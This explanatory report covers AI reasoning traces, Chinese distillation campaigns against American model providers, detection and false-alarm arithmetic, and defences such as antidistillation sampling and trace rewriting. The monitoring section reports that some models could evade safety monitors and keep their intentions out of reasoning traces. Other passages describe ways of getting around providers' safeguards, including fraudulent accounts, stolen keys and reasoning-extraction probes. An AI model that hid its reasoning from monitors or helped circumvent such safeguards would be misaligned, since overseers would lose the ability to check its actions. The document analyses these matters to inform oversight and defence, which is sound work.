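The success rates need to be read alongside the number of honest requests that the defences block, because a defence that blocked every request would stop all extraction. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI's document doesn't give this number. Anthropic puts the rate for its classifiers at under 0.1 per cent, which could still mean close to 100 wrongly blocked requests a day for a business that sends 100,000. The business would also pay for those requests, because Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since September 24, 2026, to make repeated attacks more expensive.

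Developers lose some freedom to edit conversation history. Sending a long conversation again with every request is expensive, so they often summarize old messages or shorten tool outputs. With OpenAI's new models, either change causes the API to discard the reasoning that came after it. The model then has to think again, which takes time and money and can make the answer worse. OpenAI recommends adding to the history without rewriting it, and offers a tool that shortens conversations while preserving later reasoning. Anthropic is stricter with API accounts created after August 31, 2026, which can't edit the history at all when using Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

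Encrypted blocks also create a privacy problem. A developer who wants to share a session log can find and delete passwords in the visible text, but cannot check the blocks for them. Anthropic has reduced this risk for Claude Sonnet 5.5 by accepting its traces only from the organisation that made the original request. Removing all the blocks before sharing a log is the safest option.

#### Checking what an agent is doing

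The loss of oversight is harder to measure. O'Shei wants traces as an early warning but concedes that they are not completely reliable. Still, an agent told to tidy up a database might write that it plans to delete records it considers duplicates. Someone who reads this in time can stop the deletion, but without the trace, the first sign may be that the records are missing.

Providers can reply that the reasoning still exists and they can monitor it themselves. They see traffic from all their customers and have more staff for the job than most customers do. But a provider looks for the problems it has thought of, and it may not know that this customer wanted to keep the duplicates.

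The provider's monitoring can also fail. OpenAI's safety page for GPT-6 Astra reports that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. OpenAI found no evidence that the models concealed reasoning in unrelated text, and it thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Overall, it judged Astra less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

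These findings partly support both sides. If a model can sometimes keep its intentions out of the trace, customers lose less by not seeing the trace. But monitors make mistakes, which is a good reason to let other people check the trace, and only the provider can now do so. A summary is a poor substitute because it may omit the sentence that would have worried a reader, and the customer can't compare it with the original.

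Independent auditors have the same difficulty and can't legitimately get round it. OpenAI's revised usage policies, in force since November 20, explicitly prohibit attempts to extract protected reasoning, even by people who don't train models. An auditor who wanted to know why an agent had deleted a customer's records would have to ask OpenAI for the reasoning trace.

The case for hiding reasoning is strongest against bulk collection, especially where a student model could learn dangerous skills from permitted work. It is much weaker for a customer who wants to know what went wrong with one agent on one occasion, because that customer needs only a handful of traces. After an accident, a provider could check the relevant traces for private or dangerous material and then release them, and they would be of almost no value to a distiller. This would help to explain the accident, but it would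 not give the customer the early warning that O'Shei wants.

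## Distillation campaigns and how providers detect them

The campaign that OpenAI stopped in July 2026 was small, with 16,000 requests over its two busiest days. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes another that peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges (a request and its answer) a day. Almost everything outsiders know about these campaigns comes from the companies they targeted and from the American government. Both want tougher action against Chinese developers, so it matters how they reached their conclusions.

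### The disclosures of February 2026

OpenAI had been complaining about distillation since early 2025. In February 2026 it told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and were collecting its models' answers to train a competing model, according to Maldonado's *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*. Google reported at about the same time that a single campaign had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 requests. Google called this theft of intellectual property and blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

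Anthropic followed on February 23 with much more detail. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and divided them among three Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, harmless versions of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
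| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, data analysis, image interpretation | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched its product plans |

MiniMax was responsible for about four-fifths of the traffic. DeepSeek, by far the most famous of the three, sent about 1 per cent.

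OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all decided that the distillers had broken their terms of service. Toner (2026) described this to the Senate as a contractual violation, which is much less serious than theft. Toner was also careful to say that Anthropic had "judged" the 16 million exchanges to be distillation attempts.

### Stolen keys and relayed customers

By September, Anthropic was reporting that resellers had opened accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards. They had also used stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify a paying customer's software, so that their requests appeared to come from the company that owned the key.

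Anthropic had found campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February. Between May and July, it attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. Together, these are more than ten times the total it reported in February. The February post gives no dates for its campaigns, so outsiders cannot tell how fast the traffic grew, and some of the increase may come from better detection.

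Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had also quietly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. A person who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi would get Claude's answer, and Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company unwittingly sent Anthropic internal code and working passwords from several Chinese firms this way. Threat models for distillation usually treat the teacher model's owner as the victim, but here the relaying exposed confidential data from the distiller's own customers.

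Relaying also makes the totals harder to interpret. Each relayed request served a paying customer as well as producing possible training data, and Moonshot may not have kept all of that data. The number of exchanges is therefore an upper limit on the number of training examples, which may be much lower.

### The joint advisory

Two days before Anthropic's September report, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published their joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They listed the models used and the skills copied for several of them.

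Some of these details can't be right. The agencies said DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. They also said DeepSeek used the twelve models to train V3 and R1, which it first released in December 2024 and January 2025, before any of the Claude models on the list came out. DeepSeek updated V3 and R1 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant the updates.

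Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a licence that lets anyone use and build on them. Training on that model's answers requires no false account and evades no restriction, so it doesn't belong in a list of malicious extraction.

Whoever compiled the lists may have worked from records of every American model that each company had used for any purpose, and been careless with the dates. This is a guess, but it would explain the mistakes. If it is right, a model's presence on a list is weak evidence that anyone trained on its answers.

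The agencies' claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 is harder to dismiss. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late for that, but Anthropic mentions one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models and says it has seen no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. So somebody probably did distil a Fable model, although this doesn't establish that it was Moonshot or that the data arrived in time for Kimi K3.

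The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they offered no cost estimate of their own. A rough one is possible for Claude. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges each ran to 25,000 tokens, the top of Lambert's range, and every token cost $25 per million, the bill was

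150,000 × 25,000 = 3.75 billion tokens

3,750 million tokens × $25 per million = $93,750

which is under 2 per cent of $5.6 million. DeepSeek may have taken far more from other companies' models, and Anthropic may have missed some of its traffic. The agencies may also have meant what it would have cost DeepSeek to produce such data itself, which is a much larger sum but not one that belongs in DeepSeek's accounts.

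#### How independent the agencies are

An advisory from three agencies partly repeats the companies' claims rather than independently confirming them. The agencies reported that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release, as Anthropic had announced in February. Other details, such as StepFun's use of pooled employee accounts, don't appear in Anthropic's February post, so the agencies evidently had further sources, which they didn't identify.

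The weakest claim is that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction and offered the government's awareness as an inference. Such awareness would not be surprising, since American companies had been making the accusation publicly for over a year.

The advisory is therefore useful as a description of methods, and it adds some weight to the conclusion that the named companies distilled American models. Its lists of models need checking before anyone relies on them.

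### The replies

China's commerce ministry rejected the allegations the next day. By September 18 China was also warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). The ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique. The agencies accept this, so the argument doesn't address their complaint, which is about the false accounts and the breach of terms.

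A better defence would be that American companies do the same. Interconnects reports that when OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk began by describing what AI companies "generally" do. The same article notes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models come in large part from Chinese ones. Nvidia used models that their makers had published for download, so its case is no precedent for using fraudulent accounts, though xAI's is closer to one.

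Anthropic's February post includes no response from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax, the companies Anthropic accuses, so it gives only one side of the dispute about who sent the requests and why.

### What the attributions rest on

A provider can learn very little from the name on a fraudulent account. Anthropic says it identified the three companies "with high confidence" from internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic published none of the underlying records, and OpenAI withheld its technical evidence about the July campaign.

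If Anthropic read it correctly, metadata that leads to a named researcher is strong evidence because it links the account to a person with a known employer. Shared infrastructure is weaker evidence. When Anthropic closed one group of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic moved to a second group, and some of those accounts had also been carrying requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A provider that attributed every request from such a reseller to one laboratory would get the totals wrong and might accuse the wrong company.

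The timing of a change in traffic can also mislead. While MiniMax's campaign was still running, Anthropic saw almost half the traffic switch to a new Claude model within a day. That fits a distiller who wants the best available teacher, but also an ordinary business whose software automatically selects the newest model. The switch is weak evidence on its own, but it adds some support to the evidence from the metadata and the match with MiniMax's product plans.

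A provider might show its full records to an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could then report whether the evidence points to the named company or only to a reseller, which would let outsiders check more of the provider's claim without seeing the records themselves. This would be especially helpful where the provider and the accused company compete for the same customers.

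### How the requests arrive

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese laboratory that wants Claude's answers in bulk therefore needs an intermediary.

The usual intermediary is a reseller, known as a "transfer station", that holds many accounts and sells access to them. According to SecureWorld, resellers often charge a fraction of the official price. Anthropic found one network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts open at once. Such a network mixes distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers and replaces accounts as the provider closes them.

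Requests can also come through cloud platforms, where companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer other developers' models, or through aggregators that give customers access to many models in one place. The model's developer may not know who the customer is, even though the platform does. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that some aggregators automatically obscure information about users.

Shared subscriptions are a cheaper route, because a premium subscription generally costs a fixed amount per month even if a whole team of developers uses it heavily. The agencies say that Chinese companies bought such subscriptions in bulk.

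Laboratories can also distill a model without querying it themselves. Some resellers save their customers' conversations with American models, often without telling them, and sell the transcripts to laboratories. The provider sees only the original customer, whose questions may be ordinary. Martindale writes that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but calls the purchase of other people's conversations an elusive problem. A provider can attack this trade only by finding the resellers, since closing a laboratory's own accounts does not affect it.

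### What gives a campaign away

Most distillation requests look harmless individually, so providers look for patterns across many requests and accounts. The table lists signals that Anthropic and the agencies have published, with an example of an honest customer who might trigger each one.

| Signal | Why a provider suspects distillation | Who else might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts share a payment method or registration details | One buyer may be posing as many | A university with an account for every laboratory |
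| Accounts send similar traffic at coordinated times | Software may be dividing one job among them | A retailer that updates all its shops' listings overnight |
| Thousands of prompts follow one template | Someone may be collecting examples of a single skill | A researcher running a standard test |
| A new account reaches its maximum usage immediately | The buyer may have opened it only to collect data | A start-up moving from another provider |
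| A subscription carries far more traffic than one person would | A team may be sharing it | An enthusiast who leaves several agents running |
| Prompts repeatedly ask for the model's full reasoning | Reasoning is good training material | A teacher preparing worked solutions |

Each of these signals is weak evidence alone. Anthropic found DeepSeek's accounts through a combination of identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which the university or the retailer would be less likely to produce.

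Providers can also get early warning of an attack from distillers' experiments. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different method to try to obtain Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory built a larger attack on the few that worked. A provider that notices the failures has a chance to act before the larger attack begins.

Relaying customers' requests is likely to make prompts weaker evidence of distillation, because real people's questions to Kimi would vary in subject, language and style far more than a distiller's templates do. A provider would then have to depend more on payments, timing and the behaviour of the network that carries the requests.

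### Why limits on each account fail

Distillers can stay below a cap on each account's requests by using more accounts, and some need very few requests from each:

| Campaign | Average per account | Period |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | About 670 exchanges | Not stated |
| Moonshot's relayed customers | About 56 requests | Ten days |
| The July 2026 campaign against OpenAI | About 4 requests | Two days |
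| Alibaba at its peak | About 860 exchanges | One day |

In the first case, the 24,000 accounts averaged roughly 670 of the 16 million exchanges each, which a busy office worker could send in a few months. Moonshot's relay spread its 300,000 requests across 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day per account. Any cap low enough to stop it would have been too low for ordinary customers to tolerate.

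Alibaba's campaign is the exception, since it sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through just over 3,500 accounts. A cap of 100 exchanges a day per account would have forced it to find about 30,000 accounts to keep up that pace, making the campaign more expensive and giving Anthropic more accounts to discover. The cap would also have interrupted honest programmers, because a coding agent may send a separate request for every step of a task and can pass 100 in a morning.

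A cap on a whole group of linked accounts would be harder to evade. But the provider first has to work out which accounts belong together, which is the same problem as detecting the campaign.

### Rare distillers and false alarms

Even a very accurate detector will accuse many honest customers if distillers are rare. Suppose that a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to distillers. Its detector catches 99 per cent of distillers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. These numbers are assumptions, but the detector is a good one by most standards. It flags

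5,000 × 0.99 = 4,950 distillers

9,995,000 × 0.001 = 9,995 honest customers

so about two flags in three are wrong. A provider that closed every flagged account would lose twice as many honest customers as distillers.

The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate and on how common distillers are:

| Situation | Distillers flagged | Honest customers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
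|---|---|---|---|
| The detector above | 4,950 | 9,995 | 33% |
| A tenth as many false alarms | 4,950 | About 1,000 | 83% |
| The original detector, with only 500 distillers | 495 | About 10,000 | 5% |

As the last row shows, when a provider drives distillers away, a larger share of its remaining flags falls on honest customers, even though the detector works as well as before.

One way to avoid blocking legitimate users is to check requests in two stages. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes such a system for a different purpose, stopping people from manipulating a model into giving harmful answers. A classifier that uses little compute screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. More false alarms are acceptable from the first classifier because it doesn't block anyone itself. Anthropic also uses two stages to stop attempts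 to extract reasoning.

If a first stage screened the 10 million accounts, catching 99 per cent of distillers and wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest customers, it would pass on 4,950 distillers and 99,950 honest customers. If a second stage caught 95 per cent of those distillers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of those honest customers, about 4,700 distillers and 1,000 honest customers would remain, and 82 per cent of the flags would be correct. This assumes that the second stage's errors are independent of the first's. A university wrongly flagged by one classifier may well be flagged by the other, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

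It also matters whether a provider measures false alarms per request or per account. Say that a classifier wrongly flags one honest request in a thousand, and that its mistakes are independent. A customer who sends 1,000 requests has a chance of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

of at least one false alarm. Real mistakes would cluster, with most customers seeing none and a few seeing many. Either way, a rate that is tolerable for blocking single requests is much too high for closing accounts after one flag.

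### What the defences have achieved

OpenAI has closed thousands of accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, according to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report. Closures increased in the summer of 2026. The company closes whole networks of accounts at once. This makes sense against resellers, who could otherwise move their traffic to any account left open, but it can also cut off an honest customer whose account happens to share a payment method or internet address with the network.

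These figures measure effort more than success. A reseller with 20,000 accounts could lose several thousand in a week and continue if it could replace them cheaply. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba had a second ready. To judge the effect of closures, an outsider would need to know how much data each account had supplied before it closed and how much it cost to replace.

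Anthropic's figures come closer to measuring the effect. In October 2026 the company reported that it had closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, often within two hours of an attack starting, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). Even two hours would be enough for about 250,000 exchanges at the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign.

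Anthropic estimates that the data harvested by distillers fell by 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company more precisely, as saying that the number of extracted reasoning tokens had fallen by a factor of 10 to 100. This figure covers hidden reasoning, so a distiller who needs only Claude's final answers might have lost much less. It is based on Anthropic's own estimates of what distillers obtained on its platform.

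The range is also wide. If the same reduction had applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 and 15 million would have remained. The higher figure is almost as many as the three companies in the February disclosure took in total. Even the lower figure is nearly twice the 800,000 examples on which DeepSeek trained its R1 student models. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A 90 per cent cut might therefore leave a determined distiller with enough, while a 99 per cent cut would be a much more serious obstacle.

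Anthropic said that no highly sophisticated and persistent attacker had yet tried to get past all the new defences together, and that it didn't know how long the improvement would last.

Stopping distillers also costs a provider money, because distillers pay for their requests. 许 reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic and described the lost income as meaningful. At $25 per million, a trillion output tokens would bring in $25 million, though input tokens are cheaper and probably made up much of the total. Anthropic admitted that the lost income gives providers a reason to do nothing. It also warned that blocked distillers can move to another company's less protected model.

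### Sharing what providers know

A reseller that uses several providers may not look suspicious to any of them. Suppose one payment card pays for 20 accounts at each of five companies, and each company investigates a card only when it reaches 50 accounts. No company investigates, although the card pays for 100 accounts in total.

Sharing also helps with false alarms. The odds that a flagged account belongs to a distiller are

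odds after the flag = odds before × (share of distillers flagged / share of honest customers flagged)

In the earlier example, the odds that a customer was a distiller were 5,000 to 9,995,000, or 1 to 1,999, before any flag. The detector flags distillers 990 times as often as honest customers, so a flag raises the odds to about 1 to 2. Suppose a second company has also reported the customer, and such reports are ten times as common for distillers as for honest customers. The odds rise to about 5 to 1, and the chance that the flag is correct rises from 33 to 83 per cent. This calculation assumes that the second report is independent. If both companies copied the customer's name from the same blacklist, the second report adds no new information.

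Anthropic says that it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. The obvious place for the industry to meet is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The Forum published its brief in February 2026 to publicise distillers' techniques without discouraging authorised distillation. General descriptions of techniques are easy to share, but a company can't learn from them that a particular payment card has been used elsewhere.

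The NSA, CISA and FBI want providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare activity directly. SecureWorld objects that the agencies didn't say who would organise this or what legal protection the participants would need. Both questions matter because the information concerns customers, some of them innocent, and the companies exchanging it are competitors. A mistaken report could shut a customer out of several services at once, so each shared entry should include the reason for suspicion and an expiry date.

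### When the provider is wrong

If one request is blocked, an honest customer may notice only the charge for it. Customers who repeatedly trigger the defences can face tighter usage limits and then lose their accounts. If a business has built its product on one model, losing its account can shut that product down without warning.

Some defences affect customers whom nobody suspects. Anthropic first banned editing a conversation's history for new accounts, where it sees most abuse. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the ban now covers everyone who uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 through the API. Software that breaks the rule gets an error unless its developer chooses to drop the affected reasoning. Claude may then use many more tokens, so Anthropic recommends this option only until the developer has updated the software. A programmer who switches accounts mid-session also loses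 the earlier reasoning and gets a slower reply. These customers can find out what has happened and fix it.

Customers whose accounts have been closed can ask OpenAI or Anthropic to review the decision. But a provider doesn't want to explain its evidence in full, because a distiller would learn from the explanation. An honest customer then has to answer an accusation without knowing the evidence for it. For example, a university could easily show why its laboratories share a payment card if it knew the card was the problem. A provider would risk little by disclosing that much to a customer with a verifiable address and a long history.

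The agencies advise providers to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. Customers who don't know this has happened can't appeal. SecureWorld points out that heavy users may now wonder whether their answers have been downgraded, and that a company testing a model or serving many people can look much like a distiller.

Having a person check each flag would prevent many of these mistakes, and it need not be expensive. Reviewing the example detector's 14,945 flags at half an hour each would take about 7,500 hours, or a year's work for four people. Delay is the larger problem, because a campaign like Alibaba's could collect hundreds of thousands of answers while its accounts waited for review. Temporarily capping the usage of flagged accounts would reduce that number, and honest customers would face a few hours of limited access rather than lose their accounts.

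## Changing a model's outputs to hinder copying

A provider that can't reliably tell distillers from customers can change the text it sends to all of them so that a student model trained on it learns less. This is difficult because customers read the same text that the student model is trained on.

A provider may still be able to make outputs less useful for training without making them much worse for readers, because people read for meaning while training adjusts a student model to every token. A reader hardly notices whether a sentence begins with "so" or "therefore". If one of those words were worse training material, the provider could favour it with almost no effect on the reader.

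### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman et al., 2025) turned this idea into a rule for choosing tokens. In principle, the provider could train a model on each token the teacher might write next, measure how much worse the model became at some task, and favour the most damaging tokens. The provider doesn't know which model the attacker will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy student, as a stand-in.

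Doing this for many thousands of tokens at every step would take far too long, but there is a shortcut. Let θ be the proxy's weights and ℓ(θ) its loss on a set of test problems, which is higher the worse it does. The gradient g = ∇ℓ(θ) is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest. A tiny training step on token y changes the loss in proportion to

g · ∇log p(y | θ)

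The same product is the rate at which the log-probability of y rises as the weights move along g. The provider can therefore compute g once, save a second copy of the proxy with its weights moved slightly in that direction, and compare the two copies at each token:

Δ(y) = [log p(y | θ + εg) − log p(y | θ)] / ε

This is a finite-difference estimate, which replaces a derivative with the change over a small step ε. If Δ(y) is positive, the worsened copy is more likely than the original to write y, so training on y should do harm. The teacher then draws its next token with probability proportional to

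exp(log p_teacher(y) / τ + λ Δ(y))

where τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. At λ = 0 the teacher writes as usual.

Suppose a solution so far reads "There are 3 boxes of 12 eggs," and the next token is either "so" or "anyway". The probabilities below are invented, with τ = 1 and ε = 0.1, a much larger step than a provider would use.

| | so | anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 80% | 20% |
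| Proxy's probability | 60% | 40% |
| Worsened proxy's probability | 57% | 43% |
| Δ | −0.51 | +0.72 |
| Teacher's new probability, λ = 1 | 54% | 46% |
| Teacher's new probability, λ = 2 | 25% | 75% |

A reader can cope with one out-of-place "anyway", but such oddities become more common as λ rises. Savani and colleagues give an example from a setting at which the teacher got about 71 per cent of problems right. The response began by repeating the word "fiber" several times and apologising for being unable to help with painting charges, then solved the problem correctly.

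The simplest alternative to antidistillation sampling is to raise the sampling temperature. Savani and colleagues found that raising it enough for distillation to make the student model worse cut the teacher's accuracy to 20 per cent. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher still scored 70 per cent.

### A stronger attacker

Libon and colleagues repeated the test with the same models and varied what the attacker could do. The teacher was a 7-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, the proxy was a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, and the student was Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The attacker had 5,231 prompts from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. In the original test, the teacher's accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points and the student's fell by about 40 per cent, to below its score without any distillation.

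That attacker trained on everything the teacher wrote, including gibberish. When Libon and colleagues deleted repeated passages from the collected text, the student performed better than it had before distillation at every defence strength that left the teacher at least 70 per cent accurate. This cleaning requires no extra requests and no knowledge of the defence. Resending failed problems within the same total of 5,231 requests added very little.

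Raising the query budget to twice the number of prompts let the attacker replace many of the wrong answers, and at the three mildest settings the student model recovered almost all of its lost accuracy.

Libon and colleagues then let the attacker fix the first word of every response, as some APIs allow. This raised the student's accuracy by about another five points, and with enough requests its accuracy almost fully recovered at every defence strength they considered usable. A single ordinary opening word makes the teacher more confident about what comes next, so the defence has less effect. In the eggs example, a teacher that gave "so" a probability of 99 per cent instead of 80 would still write it 89 per cent of the time at λ = 2.

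#### If honest users can retry

A provider might answer that it would never allow so many requests. Libon and colleagues reply with the matched-utility budget. The defence makes the teacher wrong more often, so honest users will ask again, and a provider that tolerates their retries has to tolerate an attacker's. They therefore set the query budget Q from the number of prompts D:

Q = D × average number of attempts an honest user needs for a correct answer

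If a defended teacher had a 70 per cent chance of solving each problem, it would need 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43 attempts on average, and an attacker with 5,231 prompts could send about 7,470 requests. Real problems differ in difficulty, and a few hard ones need many attempts, so the true average is higher. A stronger defence raises it further, which increases the attacker's request budget. Libon and colleagues estimate that at the stronger usable settings this budget would let the student recover almost completely, although they interpolated this from other measurements.

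The argument depends on honest users being able to recognise a wrong answer. A programmer who runs tests can, but someone who asks a model to work out a loan repayment often can't and will use the wrong figure. The attacker in this experiment had the correct solutions. The matched-utility budget is a fair guide to what a provider must permit, but it doesn't account for honest users who don't retry because they don't know the answer is wrong.

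### Students that choose what to learn from

An attacker can also give some responses more weight than others during training. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game that limits how far the teacher can depart from its normal responses and how far the student can depart from weighting all responses equally. If v measures how much a response helps the student, the teacher's best defence is to multiply the response's probability by exp(−λv), and the student's best reply is to multiply its training weight by exp(ηv), where η sets how selective the student is.

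These factors cancel when η equals λ and both sides measure v the same way. In practice the student has only a limited sample and has to estimate v by checking whether training on a response would reduce its errors on problems it has set aside. With η = 0.5, a response with a v of 2 would get about 88 per cent of the weight when paired with one with a v of −2.

The defence has a cheaper version, which Allouah and colleagues call Product-of-Experts. It avoids gradients and mixes the teacher's probabilities with the proxy's:

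p_new(y) ∝ p_teacher(y)^(1−γ) × p_proxy(y)^γ

This makes the teacher less likely to write text that the proxy would not have produced. With their GSM8K setting of γ = 0.65, the teacher in the egg example would write "so" 68 per cent of the time. Allouah and colleagues used the same three models as Savani and colleagues. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K.

| Defence | Teacher | Student that weights all responses equally | Student that reweights them | Time to generate a response |
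|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |

In the test with the student that reweights, antidistillation sampling lowers the teacher's and the student's scores by five points each, and it nearly triples the time needed to write each answer. Product-of-Experts does slightly better on this test. An AI judge, whose ratings mostly agreed with a person's, also found its reasoning easier to check.

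Allouah and colleagues also tried discarding every response that contained text in an unexpected script or a long run of one token. This raised the ordinary student's accuracy by only 2.6 points under antidistillation sampling, much less than Libon and colleagues gained by cleaning the responses. Cleaning probably helped more because it cut out the repeated passages and kept the rest of each response, including any good reasoning.

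The strength λ is also hard to set. When Allouah and colleagues switched to a proxy half the size without changing λ, the teacher's accuracy fell to 21 per cent. Cutting λ to about half its original value restored the accuracy. A provider would have to recalibrate the defence whenever it changed the teacher or the proxy, or risk making its own product much less accurate.

#### After reinforcement learning

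All these experiments stop when the student has finished imitating the teacher, but a serious competitor would go on to reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 per cent relative to its normal level. Students taught by the two milder versions initially scored lower than a student taught by an undefended teacher, but almost matched it after reinforcement learning. They also beat a student trained only with reinforcement learning, so the attacker still gained from the defended teacher's outputs.

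Only the strongest version had a lasting effect, and it made the teacher too bad to attract customers. Javaheri and colleagues think that even the 10 per cent loss would be too much for a real product. They tested only mathematics, with a student of half a billion weights, so the results might differ for a larger student or another subject. There is good reason to expect the same pattern, though, because the teacher's text only has to show the student how to solve some problems it couldn't solve before. Reinforcement learning then makes the student solve them reliably.

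### Rewriting the response

Another approach is to let the teacher model generate text normally and then alter it. Jiang tested nine such defences against an attacker who neither retries nor filters. A defence that fails against an attacker this weak is very unlikely to stop a stronger one.

Most of the nine defences failed. When another model paraphrased the answers as freely as possible, the student scored 69.4 per cent on competition mathematics, slightly above the 67.8 per cent it scored with no defence. Jiang also replaced up to 30 per cent of the answers with deliberately wrong ones. The student's mathematics and programming barely suffered, and its rating for general conversation fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. A provider that did this to everyone would give its customers wrong answers almost a third of the time and gain very little protection. Only removing the reasoning seriously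 harmed the student's performance, and only in mathematics.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, report much better results. They have a second model rewrite each reasoning trace so that students learn poorly from it, while keeping its meaning and the correct answer. They try many instructions for the rewriter, train proxy students on the rewritten traces, and keep the instructions that harm the students most. They assume that the distiller copies a single teacher and that the provider must rewrite each response without knowing the next request. Student accuracy fell by up to 61.3 per cent, the teacher's accuracy often rose, and stronger students lost more than weaker ones.

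On GSM8K, the optimised method of Ma and colleagues keeps too little of the reasoning to come close to escaping the trade-off. Allouah and colleagues examined the training data that Ma and colleagues had published for the method. The median trace had shrunk from 240 words to 2, and 72 per cent of the rewrites had five words or fewer. This is close to removing the reasoning altogether, the one defence that had worked for Jiang. The teacher's score didn't reflect the loss because it is based only on final answers, but a customer who wanted to follow the solution would have noticed at once.

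### Changing the randomness instead of the text

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) changes the random numbers the teacher uses to draw tokens, but not the teacher's probabilities. Software generates these numbers from a starting value called the seed, so the same prompt with the same seed gives the same answer. Normally every request gets a new seed.

Under this method, the provider groups prompts with similar meanings and counts how many times each account has asked about each group. The seed depends on the group and the count. A customer who asks for a poem about the sea three times still gets three independent poems, as before. But if fifty accounts each ask for a first poem about the sea in the same words, they all get the same poem. A distiller who spreads one job over fifty accounts therefore pays for fifty responses but gets only one distinct example.

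Diao and colleagues consider K accounts that each make T requests. In the simplest case, with no prompts, they show that the gap between a student's performance on its training data and on new data shrinks in proportion to 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT). With fifty accounts, the gap would be about seven (√50) times as large.

The experiments with language models used a large Qwen teacher and ten wordings of every problem. Matching prompts received the same seed only 70 per cent of the time, to allow for mistakes in the grouping. The table gives the students' scores as percentages. HumanEval is a programming test.

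| Test | Student | Before distillation | Ordinary seeds | Linked seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 |

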